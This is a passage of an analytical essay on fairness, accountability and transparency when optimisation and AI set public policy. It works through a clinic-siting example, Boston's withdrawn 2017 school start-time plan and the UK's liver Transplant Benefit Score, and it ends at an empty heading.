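# Fairness, accountability and transparency when AI optimises public policy: what stays contested when the system works

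## What it means to optimise a public policy

To optimise a public policy is to express its goal as a number, set out the options the government may choose between, and look for the option with the best number. Governments do this when they draw up school timetables, rank patients for donated organs, decide which households get aid, or plan where hospitals should go. The method rose to prominence in the Second World War, when American and Soviet mathematicians and economists began planning everything from wood production to air force deployments on limited budgets (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*). Today a program called an optimiser usually does the searching, and artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of problems optimisers can handle.

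Many complaints about government software concern failures, such as wrong records, bugs and inaccurate forecasts, that better engineering can address. Others concern optimisers that do exactly what policymakers asked, and more engineering does not resolve those complaints. Even a very small example can raise a complaint of this second kind.

### Two clinics, four villages

An optimisation problem has three parts. The decision variables are the things the planner may set. The objective is the quantity the planner wants to make as large or as small as possible. The constraints are conditions that every permitted option must meet, even if meeting them gives a worse value of the objective.

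Suppose a health ministry has money for two clinics to serve four villages along a single road. Ashby, at one end, has 4,000 people. Burton, ten minutes further on, has 2,000. Colne, twenty minutes beyond Burton, has 3,000. Dean, half an hour beyond Colne, has 1,000. Each clinic must be in a village, and everyone goes to the nearest clinic. The decision variables are four yes-or-no answers to whether each village gets a clinic, and the constraint is that exactly two are yes. That leaves six permitted plans, few enough to check by hand.

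Suppose the minister asks for the lowest average travel time. With clinics at Ashby and Colne, the people of those two villages do not travel at all, Burton's 2,000 travel ten minutes and Dean's 1,000 travel thirty. The total is 50,000 minutes, which over 10,000 people makes an average of five. The other plans work out the same way:

| Clinics at | Average journey (minutes) | Longest journey (minutes) |
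|---|---|---|
| Ashby and Burton | 11 | 50 |
| Ashby and Colne | 5 | 30 |
| Ashby and Dean | 11 | 30 |
| Burton and Colne | 7 | 30 |
| Burton and Dean | 10 | 20 |
| Colne and Dean | 16 | 30 |

Ashby and Colne are easily the best sites. If the minister instead wants to make the longest journey as short as possible, the best sites are Burton and Dean. Nobody then travels more than twenty minutes, but the average journey doubles to ten. Changing the objective moves both clinics, even though the villages, the road, the budget and the arithmetic stay the same.

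The average-time plan is hard on Dean because it can keep the same clinic sites even if Dean is much farther away. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) restates the standard result that, on a line, the site with the smallest total distance is the median, the point with as many people on one side as on the other. Three quarters of the people at the Colne end of the road live in Colne, so the clinic for that end stands in Colne. If Dean were another half hour down the road, its people would travel a full hour, yet Ashby and Colne would remain the best pair on average, at eight minutes against ten for the next-best pairs. The best pair would eventually change if Dean were far enough away. Averaging also sets the welfare weights, meaning how much a unit of benefit to one person counts compared with a unit to another. A minute saved in Ashby counts the same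 as a minute saved in Dean, however long the journey already is.

Planners have used both objectives for decades. *Measuring and optimizing spatial accessibility to emergency medical services*, a study of ambulance siting, sorts the standard models into median problems, which minimise total travel, center problems, which minimise the longest journey, and coverage models, which count how many people live within some limit. In the four villages, a coverage model can support either objective, depending on which round number someone chooses as the service standard. With a limit of fifteen minutes, Ashby and Colne reach 9,000 people and Burton and Dean only 7,000, so Dean gets no clinic. With a limit of twenty, Burton and Dean reach everyone, and Dean gets one.

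There is also no single agreed "fair" objective to set against an efficient one. *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026) lists several that researchers have proposed, including minimising the maximum distance, the gap between any two people's distances, or the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) placed one facility among three groups of clients and got a different best site from each objective. Minimising total distance put it near the middle of one group. Minimising the average distance of the worst-placed group cut one group's average from 0.89 to 0.54, in the units of their example, but raised the average over all clients from 0.35 to 0.48.

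The Burton and Colne plan has the same longest journey as the Ashby and Colne plan but a worse average, so nobody who cares only about these two goals has a reason to choose it. Four of the six plans can be ruled out this way. The other two make up the trade-off frontier, the set of options in which improving one goal means worsening another. An optimiser can find the frontier, but choosing a plan on it takes further judgment.

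Real problems have the same shape. Lesniowski and Terliesner (2026), in *Impact of linear programming-based optimization of pediatric hospital location and quantity*, asked which 315 of Germany's 1,023 acute hospitals should treat children if the country could reassign the service freely. They divided the map into small hexagons and wrote the problem like this:

minimise the sum of x(c,h) · w(c,h) over every hexagon c and hospital h

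Here w(c,h) is the driving time from the hexagon to the hospital, multiplied by the local population density, and x(c,h) is 1 if the hexagon's patients go to that hospital and 0 if they do not. Similarly, y(h) is 1 if the hospital treats children and 0 if it does not. Each hexagon must be assigned to exactly one hospital, that hospital must treat children, and exactly 315 hospitals must do so.

The objective is total travel time. Germany's regulator uses a different test, whether children can reach a hospital within forty minutes by car. At present 9.17 per cent cannot (23.76 per cent in predominantly rural regions, 2.11 per cent in urban ones). The computed plan improved both measures, cutting the median journey by 5.5 per cent and the share of patients beyond forty minutes by 36.1 per cent. This was possible because the existing arrangement of hospitals is some way from the frontier, the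 set of plans in which neither measure can improve without worsening the other. The best argument for optimising at all is that a country may be able to make progress on two goals before it has to choose between them.

### Where AI comes in

In the village example, the travel times were known and there were few enough plans to list in a table. Governments seldom have such complete data or so few options, and AI now does four jobs that were done by hand in the example.

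One use of AI in optimising policy is predicting outcomes. In June 2026 the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Met Office, the national weather service, announced joint work on AI weather forecasting to help other countries prepare for extreme weather, as Hunt reported in *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*. Such forecasts are inputs to optimisation, supplying the numbers for an objective such as expected flood damage. Weather is well suited to this kind of prediction. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that projecting past data forward can work where physical laws govern the data, but that with social data it yields a true prediction only if the future repeats the past. The claim about social data seems too strong, since a forecast can be useful without being exact, but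 forecasts of crime or school enrolment deserve more suspicion than forecasts of rain.

Another job is search. The number of ways to pick 315 hospitals out of 1,023 has more than 270 digits, so no computer could list them all. The German study found the best set without doing so, using linear programming, a classical method that many people would not call AI. Ethiopia's planners have a harder version of the problem. Their health ministry wants to build or upgrade more than 2,000 rural health posts, at $300,000 to $400,000 each, and learns its budget year by year. For *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*, Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) built a planning tool with the ministry's staff. The objective is the number of people within two hours' walk of a post. The constraints are each year's budget and a target share of posts for each district, which planners can base on, for instance,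 how many women there give birth at home without help. The program adds posts one at a time, always where the next one reaches the most new people. The paper presents the results as a proof of concept, not as official policy.

AI can also learn a decision rule from data, such as "treat the sites with these features". Unlike a single plan, the rule can be applied to new cases. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) does this for environmental policy, where treating one place may benefit another far away, as when a filter on one chimney changes hospital admissions downwind. The method considers only rules on the trade-off frontier and, within a cost limit, looks for the one with the least imbalance in welfare between subgroups.

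The newest use of AI in policymaking is simulating policies with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) searches for income tax schedules and tests them on simulated taxpayers, played by language models, who differ in occupation and attitude to redistribution. *Before It Goes Public*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes a more modest tool named Echo, in which AI personas read a public message before its release to catch misreadings its drafters missed.

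Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, combined simulation with search. Members of the public had proposed 31 actions against political manipulation by AI-generated media, such as giving people more control over their news feeds. Each action is in or out, so there are 2 to the power of 31 possible packages, just over two billion. For each package it tried, the program had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if those actions were in force, and a second model, fitted to the ratings of ordinary people, scored how bad things still were. The total score was

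α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

and a genetic algorithm, which breeds better packages out of good ones, hunted for high totals. With the three weights equal, it settled on a few cheap and popular actions. With the weight on harm reduction turned up, it chose many more. The authors stress that they mean "optima" in a mathematical and not a normative sense. The Greek letters do the same work as the minister's choice between average and longest journey.

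### Optimising is not automating

Optimisation and automation can each occur without the other, though people tend to conflate them in public debate. Automation means having a machine make decisions that a person would otherwise make case by case.

| | A person takes the decision | A machine takes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **No search for a best option** | Ordinary discretion: a minister and advisers settle on a policy | A fixed benefit rule run by computer: every family that meets the conditions gets the same payment |
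| **A search for a best option** | A computed plan adopted by a committee: officials vote on a list of clinic sites | A system that optimises and decides: traffic lights that retime themselves to minimise delay |

Critics of optimisers sometimes forget to compare them with human discretion. Laura Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls from her time in the British government seeing policy made overnight by "four blokes from the same school", in a room in Downing Street, over pizza and beer. Nobody wrote down the objective they had in mind.

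Peru's household targeting system is similar to the fixed benefit rule. It uses administrative data to produce poverty classifications that support decisions on who may receive welfare, as the London School of Economics (LSE) describes in *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. The system sorts households rather than searching for the best way to spend a budget, though a government could easily use the classifications in such a search.

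Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, report that expert judgment and negotiation still dominate the final choice of sites for health posts. They extended the planning tool so that a language model could move posts between districts in response to written advice, while planners set how much coverage to preserve. In all three regions they tested, coverage fell as the plan followed the advice more closely. A language model also wrote the advice and scored how well the plan followed it, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real Ethiopian experts. The direction is to be expected, though, because an official who overrides a computed plan to favour a district with poor health is pursuing a different objective from the one in the program.

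For the same reason, the usual remedy for automation, requiring a human to make the final decision, does not carry over. It addresses the worry that machines are deciding, but it does not help Dean if a committee approves the average-time plan because it has the best average time.

### The flawless optimiser

An optimiser is working as intended when the data are adequate, the code matches the specification, and the option it chooses does best on the stated objective.

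A policy can fail the first condition even when no computer is involved. Gilbert describes a £3.7 billion British reform of 2014 that paid private companies to reduce reoffending among people on probation, although the reoffending figures take two years to arrive and nobody can attribute them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, while the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent. Using AI to simulate survey respondents creates a newer problem of the same kind. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026), Smith found that these respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. A government that tuned a policy on them would be relying on a distorted picture of public opinion.

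The second condition fails through ordinary bugs. The third fails more often than the word "optimal" suggests, because the best option can be infeasible to find on large problems. Choo and colleagues give a toy map on which their one-at-a-time method covers 62 people, an expert's plan covers 60, and a mixture of the two covers 67, which is the maximum. For the full multi-year problem, they can guarantee only half the coverage of the best plan of the same type. All of these failures are defects, in that the system misses its own goal and everybody involved would like it fixed.

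Now suppose that the ministry knows every journey time to the second, the code has no bugs, and the program has checked all six plans. The ministry builds at Ashby and Colne. Someone in Dean can no longer say that the figures are wrong, that the program made a mistake, or that it missed a plan that was better on the minister's terms. But they can still ask why the average journey should count rather than the longest, why the budget stops at two clinics, who decided, and whether anyone in Dean had a chance to object before building began. Minimising the longest journey instead would not end the argument, because 4,000 people in Ashby would then want to know why they had lost a nearby clinic.

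Larger governments face complaints of this second kind too. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, notes that a significant share of American government AI is used to look for fraud, noncompliance and operational risk, while eligible people forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Even a perfect fraud detector would not answer this complaint, because it is about what the government chose to look for.

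Most of what stays contested when the system works concerns fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness concerns whether a policy distributes benefits and burdens in a way that can be justified to the people who come off worst. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Transparency means that the people a decision affects can learn how officials reached it and by what standard.

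Outsiders cannot always easily tell a defect from a dispute over values. Suppose many households in Dean have no car, and the program used driving times. If the ministry asked for the lowest travel time and its analysts used driving times for everyone, the data were inadequate, and the analysts should correct them. If the ministry asked for the lowest driving time, the optimiser worked as intended, and the residents are objecting to the ministry's choice of proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for what policymakers care about. The residents have the same walk and the same complaint in both cases, so they would need to see the ministry's written goal to tell the cases apart.

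## Why an objective set by authorised policymakers can still be disputed

In the four-village example, a minister with the legal power to site clinics asked for the lowest average journey, and the program found it with clinics at Ashby and Colne. The people of Dean object. A defender of the plan can answer them with a short argument:

1. Officials with lawful authority chose the goal.
2. The optimiser found the option that serves the goal best.
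3. So objectors should seek to replace the officials, not dispute the result.

This argument from authorisation has considerable merit. People disagree about what is fair, and a government that waited for them to agree would never build a clinic. Lawful procedures let it act despite the disagreement, and they give the losers a reason to accept the outcome, since the same procedures will sometimes favour them. Reopening a settled decision tends to reward whoever has the time and connections to complain. An optimiser even seems to strengthen the case, because it applies a formula where an official might favour relatives in Ashby.

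Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) come close to making this argument in *From School Buses to Start Times*. They write in a draft of the paper that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" and not by the "political whims of special interest groups". They built the optimiser behind Boston's plan for new school start times. The city's school committee unanimously backed the policy on 6 December 2017, but the superintendent withdrew the timetable on 22 December.

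### Buses and bells in Boston

Boston spent $120 million in 2016 busing nearly 30,000 pupils to school on 650 buses, according to law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. The district staggered school opening times, at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools. It had assigned most of these times in 1990 under a policy of rotating schools through the three slots every five years, but it never rotated them. Bertsimas and colleagues report that by 2017, 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to open later.

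In 2017 the district held a contest, with $15,000 in prizes, for programs to route the buses and set school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both parts. The bus routes were a success but the start times were not, and people often confuse the two.

The routing program first assigns pupils to stops within walking distance and links the stops into trips. For each school it keeps several alternative sets of trips, some using fewer buses and some giving shorter rides. It then compares combinations across the whole city and picks the one that gets the most use out of each bus, because the best routes for one school can leave buses far from the next school. The team found a way to serve Boston with 530 buses. The district cautiously took 50 off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.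 As with Germany's children's hospitals, the old arrangement was some way from the trade-off frontier. Boston kept the computed routes after the timetable collapsed.

Start times are harder, because moving one school changes which buses are free for the others. For each school, the designers scored how undesirable each possible start time would be. For each pair of schools, they scored how badly the bus trips would fit together at each pair of times. The problem then looks like this:

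minimise the sum of a(S, t) over every school S, plus the sum of b(S, t, S′, t′) over every pair of schools S and S′

Here t and t′ are the start times of S and S′, a is the penalty for one school's time, and b is the penalty for a pair. Planners can include any goal they can express through these penalties, and weights determine how much each goal counts. The program starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats until no such change improves the timetable.

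The goals came out of a consultation that the district began in 2016. The district wanted as many high-school students as possible to start after 8:00, as few elementary pupils as possible to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with high special-education needs, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve all of this equitably. The MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs among these goals, and the district chose one. The school committee approved the policy on 6 December, and the district announced the new times the next day.

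The plan did very well against those goals. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 per cent to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. A later paper on the project, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, puts the additional saving at $12 million a year, while Goodman gives up to $15 million and the designers' draft up to $18 million. In the second part of the essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, Goodman reports that around 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most desirable slot. Under the old timetable, that slot was the most common only for white students, 39 per cent of whom started then.

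To achieve this, the plan would have changed the start times of 105 of the city's 125 schools, by a median of one hour. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and another five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*.

A petition against the plan drew more than 8,000 signatures. Opponents packed a school committee meeting on 13 December, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked for a delay. One of them, Michelle Wu, then the council's president and later the city's mayor, promised to vote against the schools budget if the plan went ahead. Members of the school committee also wanted to revisit the times, according to the Boston Herald's *School committee members call for board to 'revisit' bell times* (2017). The superintendent,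 Tommy Chang, called ten public meetings and then withdrew the timetable. In a letter to families, reproduced in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang maintained that the schedule would have achieved its goal, but conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The later high-school starts and the further savings did not happen.

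### What the parents disputed

Few people opposed the main goal of letting high-school students start later. At one public meeting in the Mattapan neighbourhood, nobody disputed the benefit, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*, though some worried about sports and homework. Elsewhere, a few families said that a later finish would make teenagers lose their after-school jobs.

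People disagreed more about how much each goal should count, especially saving money. Deb Putnam, who coordinates a Boston group that campaigns for later starts, summed up the public's impression in Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*: "You're reducing the bus budget by making me pay for daycare." After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*. The $12 million was a saving to the school district, whose stated goals did not count what parents would spend on childcare, so moving a cost to families looked like a gain.

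Many angry parents also objected to the size of the changes. They told WBUR that they supported later start times for high schools but did not see why their own schools' hours had to move so far. The Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury would have finished at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, an attorney with a five-year-old son there, expected the boy to spend eleven hours a day at school while both parents worked.

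Officials were aware of this problem. Goodman notes that they told the school committee they had chosen their goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". They could have included that goal. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (Banerjee and Smilowitz, 2018) describes a model that minimises the worst burden from a changed start time, then reduces the next-worst burdens in turn.

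Leaving stability out also made the plan seem to involve fewer trade-offs than it did. The designers found that Boston could have fewer early high schools and fewer late elementary schools at little or no cost. But no timetable is more stable than the existing one, so once stability counts as a goal, the old timetable is back on the trade-off frontier and every reform gives up some stability.

Finally, parents disputed the process. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the committee, reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff answered the district's survey. They rated possible start times from 1 to 7, which showed which times they liked but not whether they would accept an earlier elementary school start in return for a later high school start. An article in the Bay State Banner, which put the case of parents and students who worked with the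 Boston Education Justice Alliance, complained about this omission. Few parents understood that the two start times were connected, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). Chang admitted at the Mattapan meeting that the outreach "was not deep enough".

Accounts differ on which complaint was decisive. The designers' later paper attributes the failure to the size of the change. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on interactive optimisation, says the plan failed because people felt excluded. Goodman thinks both mattered, and calls the algorithm a scapegoat for anger about a sudden and substantial change. Joi Ito of MIT's Media Lab co-signed a newspaper article criticising the officials, but had second thoughts after meeting the designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that people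 who understood what the algorithm was optimising for would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole.

The process surely mattered, since San Francisco later changed the times of all 133 of its schools after letting people explore the options. But Ito's explanation leaves out a lot. Even if Banfield had understood every term in the objective and agreed that Boston as a whole would gain, the family would still have had nobody to collect a five-year-old at 1:55. Better consultation could have helped mainly by producing a different timetable. Goodman concedes that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however the district explained it.

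### Who really chose the goal

Boston's school committee had the authority to set start times, but officials often approve a broad aim and leave analysts to choose the formula. Boston wanted young children home before dark. The designers translated that aim into minimising the number of elementary pupils who finished after 4:00. By that measure, moving a school's finish from 4:10 to 3:55 is exactly as good as moving it to 1:55, so the choice between them depends on other goals, such as saving buses. A Mendell parent could fully support the aim and still object to a formula that treated those two times as equal. Similarly, the high-school goal gave full credit for a start just after 8:00, although the medical advice was 8:30.

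Defenders of the plan can reply that every government delegates details, that no committee could vote on each penalty and weight, and that in Boston the district, not the MIT team, made the final choice. This is a good reply if someone in authority has checked how the details affect the result, but often nobody has. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a planning program that took some of its weights from a survey, and lists as a limitation the extent to which the team explored how those weights might affect the results. Without checking these effects, officials cannot know which technical choices determined who lost out.

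Officials also often approve a goal before they see who will lose by it. The Boston committee voted a day before the district announced the times, and within a week some members wanted to revisit the policy. Roy Karp, whose daughter had complex medical needs, complained that the special-education parents' council learned of the policy only two days before its announcement. The district's presentation lists a meeting with that council on 13 November, two days before officials took the proposal to the committee, and Karp may have meant that meeting.

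A committee that sees which schools are affected before it votes can protect the ones its members favour, which is a reason to withhold the schools' names. The designers warn that when a district changes times piecemeal, "the most vocal and best connected schools" may benefit most, and a principal quoted in the district's own presentation asked it not to give preference to certain schools. This risk doesn't justify withholding the size of the losses, because the district could have told the committee that 17 schools would open two or more hours earlier without naming them.

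The main weakness of the second premise, that the optimiser found the best option, is that a different objective would have produced a different "best" plan, as with the clinics. The search method also does not guarantee the best possible timetable for a given objective. Sebastien Martin, one of the designers, told Route Fifty (*How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, 2019) that even the most powerful computers cannot find a perfect bus plan for a district as large as Boston. This limit matters less, because the people who packed meetings were not objecting that a slightly higher-scoring timetable might exist.

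### What authority settles

If the committee had understood every detail and seen every loss before it voted, that would establish its right to decide. Its decision could still be unjust, just as a lawful tax can be unfair.

Both sides in Boston appealed to equity. Goodman points out that the word could mean spreading the unpopular early starts equally among demographic groups, spreading the disruption equally, or giving families times that suit their different needs. At the 13 December meeting, Chang defended the plan as "the most equitable decisions for the entire school system", and could point to an even spread of start times. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights answered that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same 1:55 finish would burden them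 more. The district had already recognised in its equity statement that change might be especially hard for lower-income families.

In *BPS Parent*, an article for the Dorchester Reporter, Karp said that the plan achieved racial parity by making things worse for everyone. The number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would have risen from 6 to 29. But Goodman's figures show students in every major group gaining access to the 8:00 to 9:00 slot, so "everyone" is too strong. The plan would have given more students a good start time while also giving many more elementary schools a very early one. Both sides could accept all these numbers and still disagree, because which count matters more is a question of values.

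Defenders of deference are right that committees are needed because people disagree about justice, and that a committee required to satisfy every idea of equity could never act. This gives families a reason to obey the timetable if it takes effect, but not to stop arguing against it. They can oppose a decision through petitions, testimony, lawsuits and letters from councillors without disobeying it or removing the people who made it. In Boston, people used these methods to ask officials to use their authority differently, and the officials did.

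Replacing the committee's members would have been difficult in any case, because Boston's mayor appoints them from a shortlist. Minutes of the Boston School Committee Nominating Panel show that it prepares three to five names for each seat. Voters could influence the committee only through their choice of mayor, which also depended on everything else the city does. The elected councillors had little formal power over the timetable either. When one of them introduced a resolution disapproving of it, the council could not vote that day because its rules required unanimous consent, according to Fort Point Boston (2017). Some parents later sought a change in who governs the schools. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* recounts that the council held a hearing in December 2018 on replacing the appointed committee with an elected one. By then the new start times would already have been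 in force for a term.

### Claims that a better total cannot outweigh

Some claims, such as rights, limit what a majority may trade away, however much it would gain. In an optimisation problem, these claims belong among the constraints. If they go into the objective instead, even with a heavy weight, a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh them.

The MIT team's routing program treats some pupils' needs as fixed requirements. A pupil who uses a wheelchair must have a bus with a lift, and a pupil who needs collecting from home must be picked up at the front door. The program cannot break either requirement to make savings elsewhere. In the team's start-time plan, the needs of special-education pupils were instead one priority for planners to balance against others.

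Boston's plan moved the opening of the Henderson School in Dorchester from 8:30 to 7:15, although the Henderson included a high school and the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. It was the city's only school for all ages that taught children with serious medical and behavioural needs alongside everyone else. Karp's three-year-old daughter went there with a walker, a feeding tube and a nurse, and the family needed almost two hours to get out of the house. If the promise was a firm condition, someone left out a constraint and the early start was a defect. If it was one priority among several, the optimiser may have worked as intended, and the parents' quarrel was with officials who let bus savings compete with these children's needs at all.

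The problem with this objection is that almost any strong interest can be presented as a right. Wu said that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next. Since the median change was an hour, such a cap could have ruled out a large part of the plan, including some of the gains for high-school students. If every school and family had its own constraint, the only permitted timetable might be the old one. So a majority may reasonably trade away some stability, but a sick child's ability to get to school safely has a much better claim to protection. Deciding which interests to protect takes moral argument, and the legal power to set start times does not settle the question.

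### Losers and loud objectors

Perhaps the best reply to all these objections is that every policy creates losers, and that the losers who organise are seldom typical. In the district's survey, even among parents at a single large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The designers made a similar point to Ito about the protests, using a photograph in which nearly all the protesting parents were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school system. People who gained from the plan had less reason to turn up. One Henderson parent told WBUR that she was "psyched" to have her three children home earlier.

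This should make officials cautious about treating a crowded meeting as a measure of public opinion, but it does less to answer the objections raised there. One photograph is weak evidence about a movement that included the NAACP, and an unrepresentative parent can still be right that a 1:55 finish is unworkable. The consultation behind the plan had a similar bias. Bertsimas and colleagues found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower survey response rates, which weakens their claim that the community had agreed on the standard.

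Even if someone must lose, people can also dispute how much they should lose and how much help they should get. When Fort Wayne, Indiana, made a similar switch to later high school start times, its YMCA expanded after-school care from at most 350 children to 1,200. Officials in Saint Paul, Minnesota, postponed their change several times and gave families long notice, but still went ahead with early elementary starts that about half of families had opposed in surveys. Jackie Turner, the district's operations chief, told Education Next that a decision based on popularity would have gone the other way.

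Boston's withdrawal also left some people worse off, including teenagers who would have slept later and elementary pupils who still finished after 4:00. The timetable they were left with had no special claim to being authorised, because the 1990 policy had called for schools to take turns with the worst slots and the district had not enforced this for 27 years.

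## How the choice of measure decides who benefits: liver transplants in the United Kingdom

Boston's planners wanted young children home before dark, and the program measured this by the number of pupils who finished school after 4:00. Planners nearly always have to use a proxy like this, and the proxy can matter more than the stated aim. Few people would dispute the aim of the United Kingdom's system for allocating donated livers, which is to have fewer patients die waiting and to add as much life as possible with each liver. The proxy is the number of extra days a patient can expect to live over the next five years. That five-year limit strongly affects whether a liver goes to someone aged 30 or someone aged 65.

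### From a broad aim to a score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. According to the scheme's developers, the body had previously offered each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre then chose a patient mainly by need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). NHS Blood and Transplant expected the change to produce more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list (*National Liver Offering Scheme*).

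Those two results can conflict. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains in a guide for patients that the health service considered three goals, each of which would give priority to a different person. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest may not live as long after a transplant. Ranking by utility prioritises whoever will live longest with the new liver, so the sickest wait and more of them die. Ranking by benefit prioritises whoever would gain the most extra life from a transplant.

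The agency had set up a working group in November 2013 to find the system with the fewest waiting-list deaths and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later the group recommended allocating livers by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). To compare the options, the developers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocating livers to a separate set of past patients under each model alone and under the two combined. They judged the results by deaths on the list and by life-years, and the combined model did best.

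### How the score works

The combined model produces the Transplant Benefit Score. It applies to livers from donors who have died of brain injury, and only after some other patients have had their chance, including people whose livers have suddenly failed and those who need several organs. For most other adults, the allocation goes like this:

1. A random draw sends the liver to the main list nine times in ten. The rest of the time it goes to a list for "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, where patients rank by waiting time.
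2. On the main list, the program sets aside patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, and applies rules on blood groups.
3. For each remaining patient, it predicts survival with this particular liver and survival without a transplant, using 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. They include blood tests, kidney support, tumour size and age.
4. It subtracts one prediction from the other and offers the liver to the patient with the highest result. If that patient's doctors decline, the offer moves down the list.

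So the scheme solves a small optimisation problem for every liver. The weight limit is a constraint, and the objective is

score = (expected days alive in the next five years with this liver) − (expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant)

An expected day is a day multiplied by the chance of living to see it, so an 80 per cent chance of being alive on a certain date counts as 0.8 of a day. The program adds up these values over five years, so neither prediction can be higher than about 1,825 days, however long the patient might live afterwards.

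### What the five-year limit does

In 2024, researchers published a study of how the score treats different ages, using records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Their median predictions, in days, were:

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
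| Gap | 1,336 | 712 |

The older group's gap is nearly twice as large. (The median scores in the study were 1,317 and 706, because the gap between two medians is not quite the median of the individual gaps.)

The older group leads by 624 days, and 598 of them come from the predictions of survival without a transplant. The predictions with a transplant hardly differ, since both are close to the ceiling of 1,825 days. Doctors put people on the list only if they expect them to live at least five years after a transplant, so a five-year measure can do little to distinguish between them. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, although its designers adopted it to take account of more than need.

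The ceiling also limits how high a younger patient can score. Someone with 861 expected days without a transplant could score at most 964, even if the operation were certain to keep them alive for the full five years. Three quarters of the older patients in the study scored at least 1,116.

Some invented lifetimes show what the limit leaves out. Suppose that a 65-year-old will live for one year without a transplant and ten years with one, while a 30-year-old will live for three years without and thirty-five with. The gain from a transplant depends on how many years the planners count:

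| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old (years) | Gain for the 30-year-old (years) | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | The 65-year-old |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | The 65-year-old |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | A tie |
| 20 | 9 | 17 | The 30-year-old |
| No limit | 9 | 32 | The 30-year-old |

Removing the cap reverses the ranking, but doubling it to ten years does not. With these lifetimes, the 30-year-old ranks first only if the planners count more than twelve years. To predict that far ahead from experience, they would need records of people who had transplants more than twelve years ago, when treatment may have been different.

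With the same invented patients, someone who cares about life-years might still treat the 65-year-old first, because the 30-year-old can wait. If a second suitable liver arrives in two years and the wait does no lasting harm, treating the older patient first saves both, for a total of about 45 years of life. Treating the younger patient first gives 36, because the older one dies before the second liver arrives. If no second liver ever comes, treating the older patient first gives only 13 years, while treating the younger one first still gives 36. The better choice therefore depends on the supply of livers as well as on the two patients.

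In practice a second liver is likely but far from certain. Of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24, 61 per cent had a transplant within a year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Waiting can also do a lot of harm that counting days alive does not measure. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a patient who waited more than three years, became too ill to work, and had to restart a career from nothing.

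### What happened to patients

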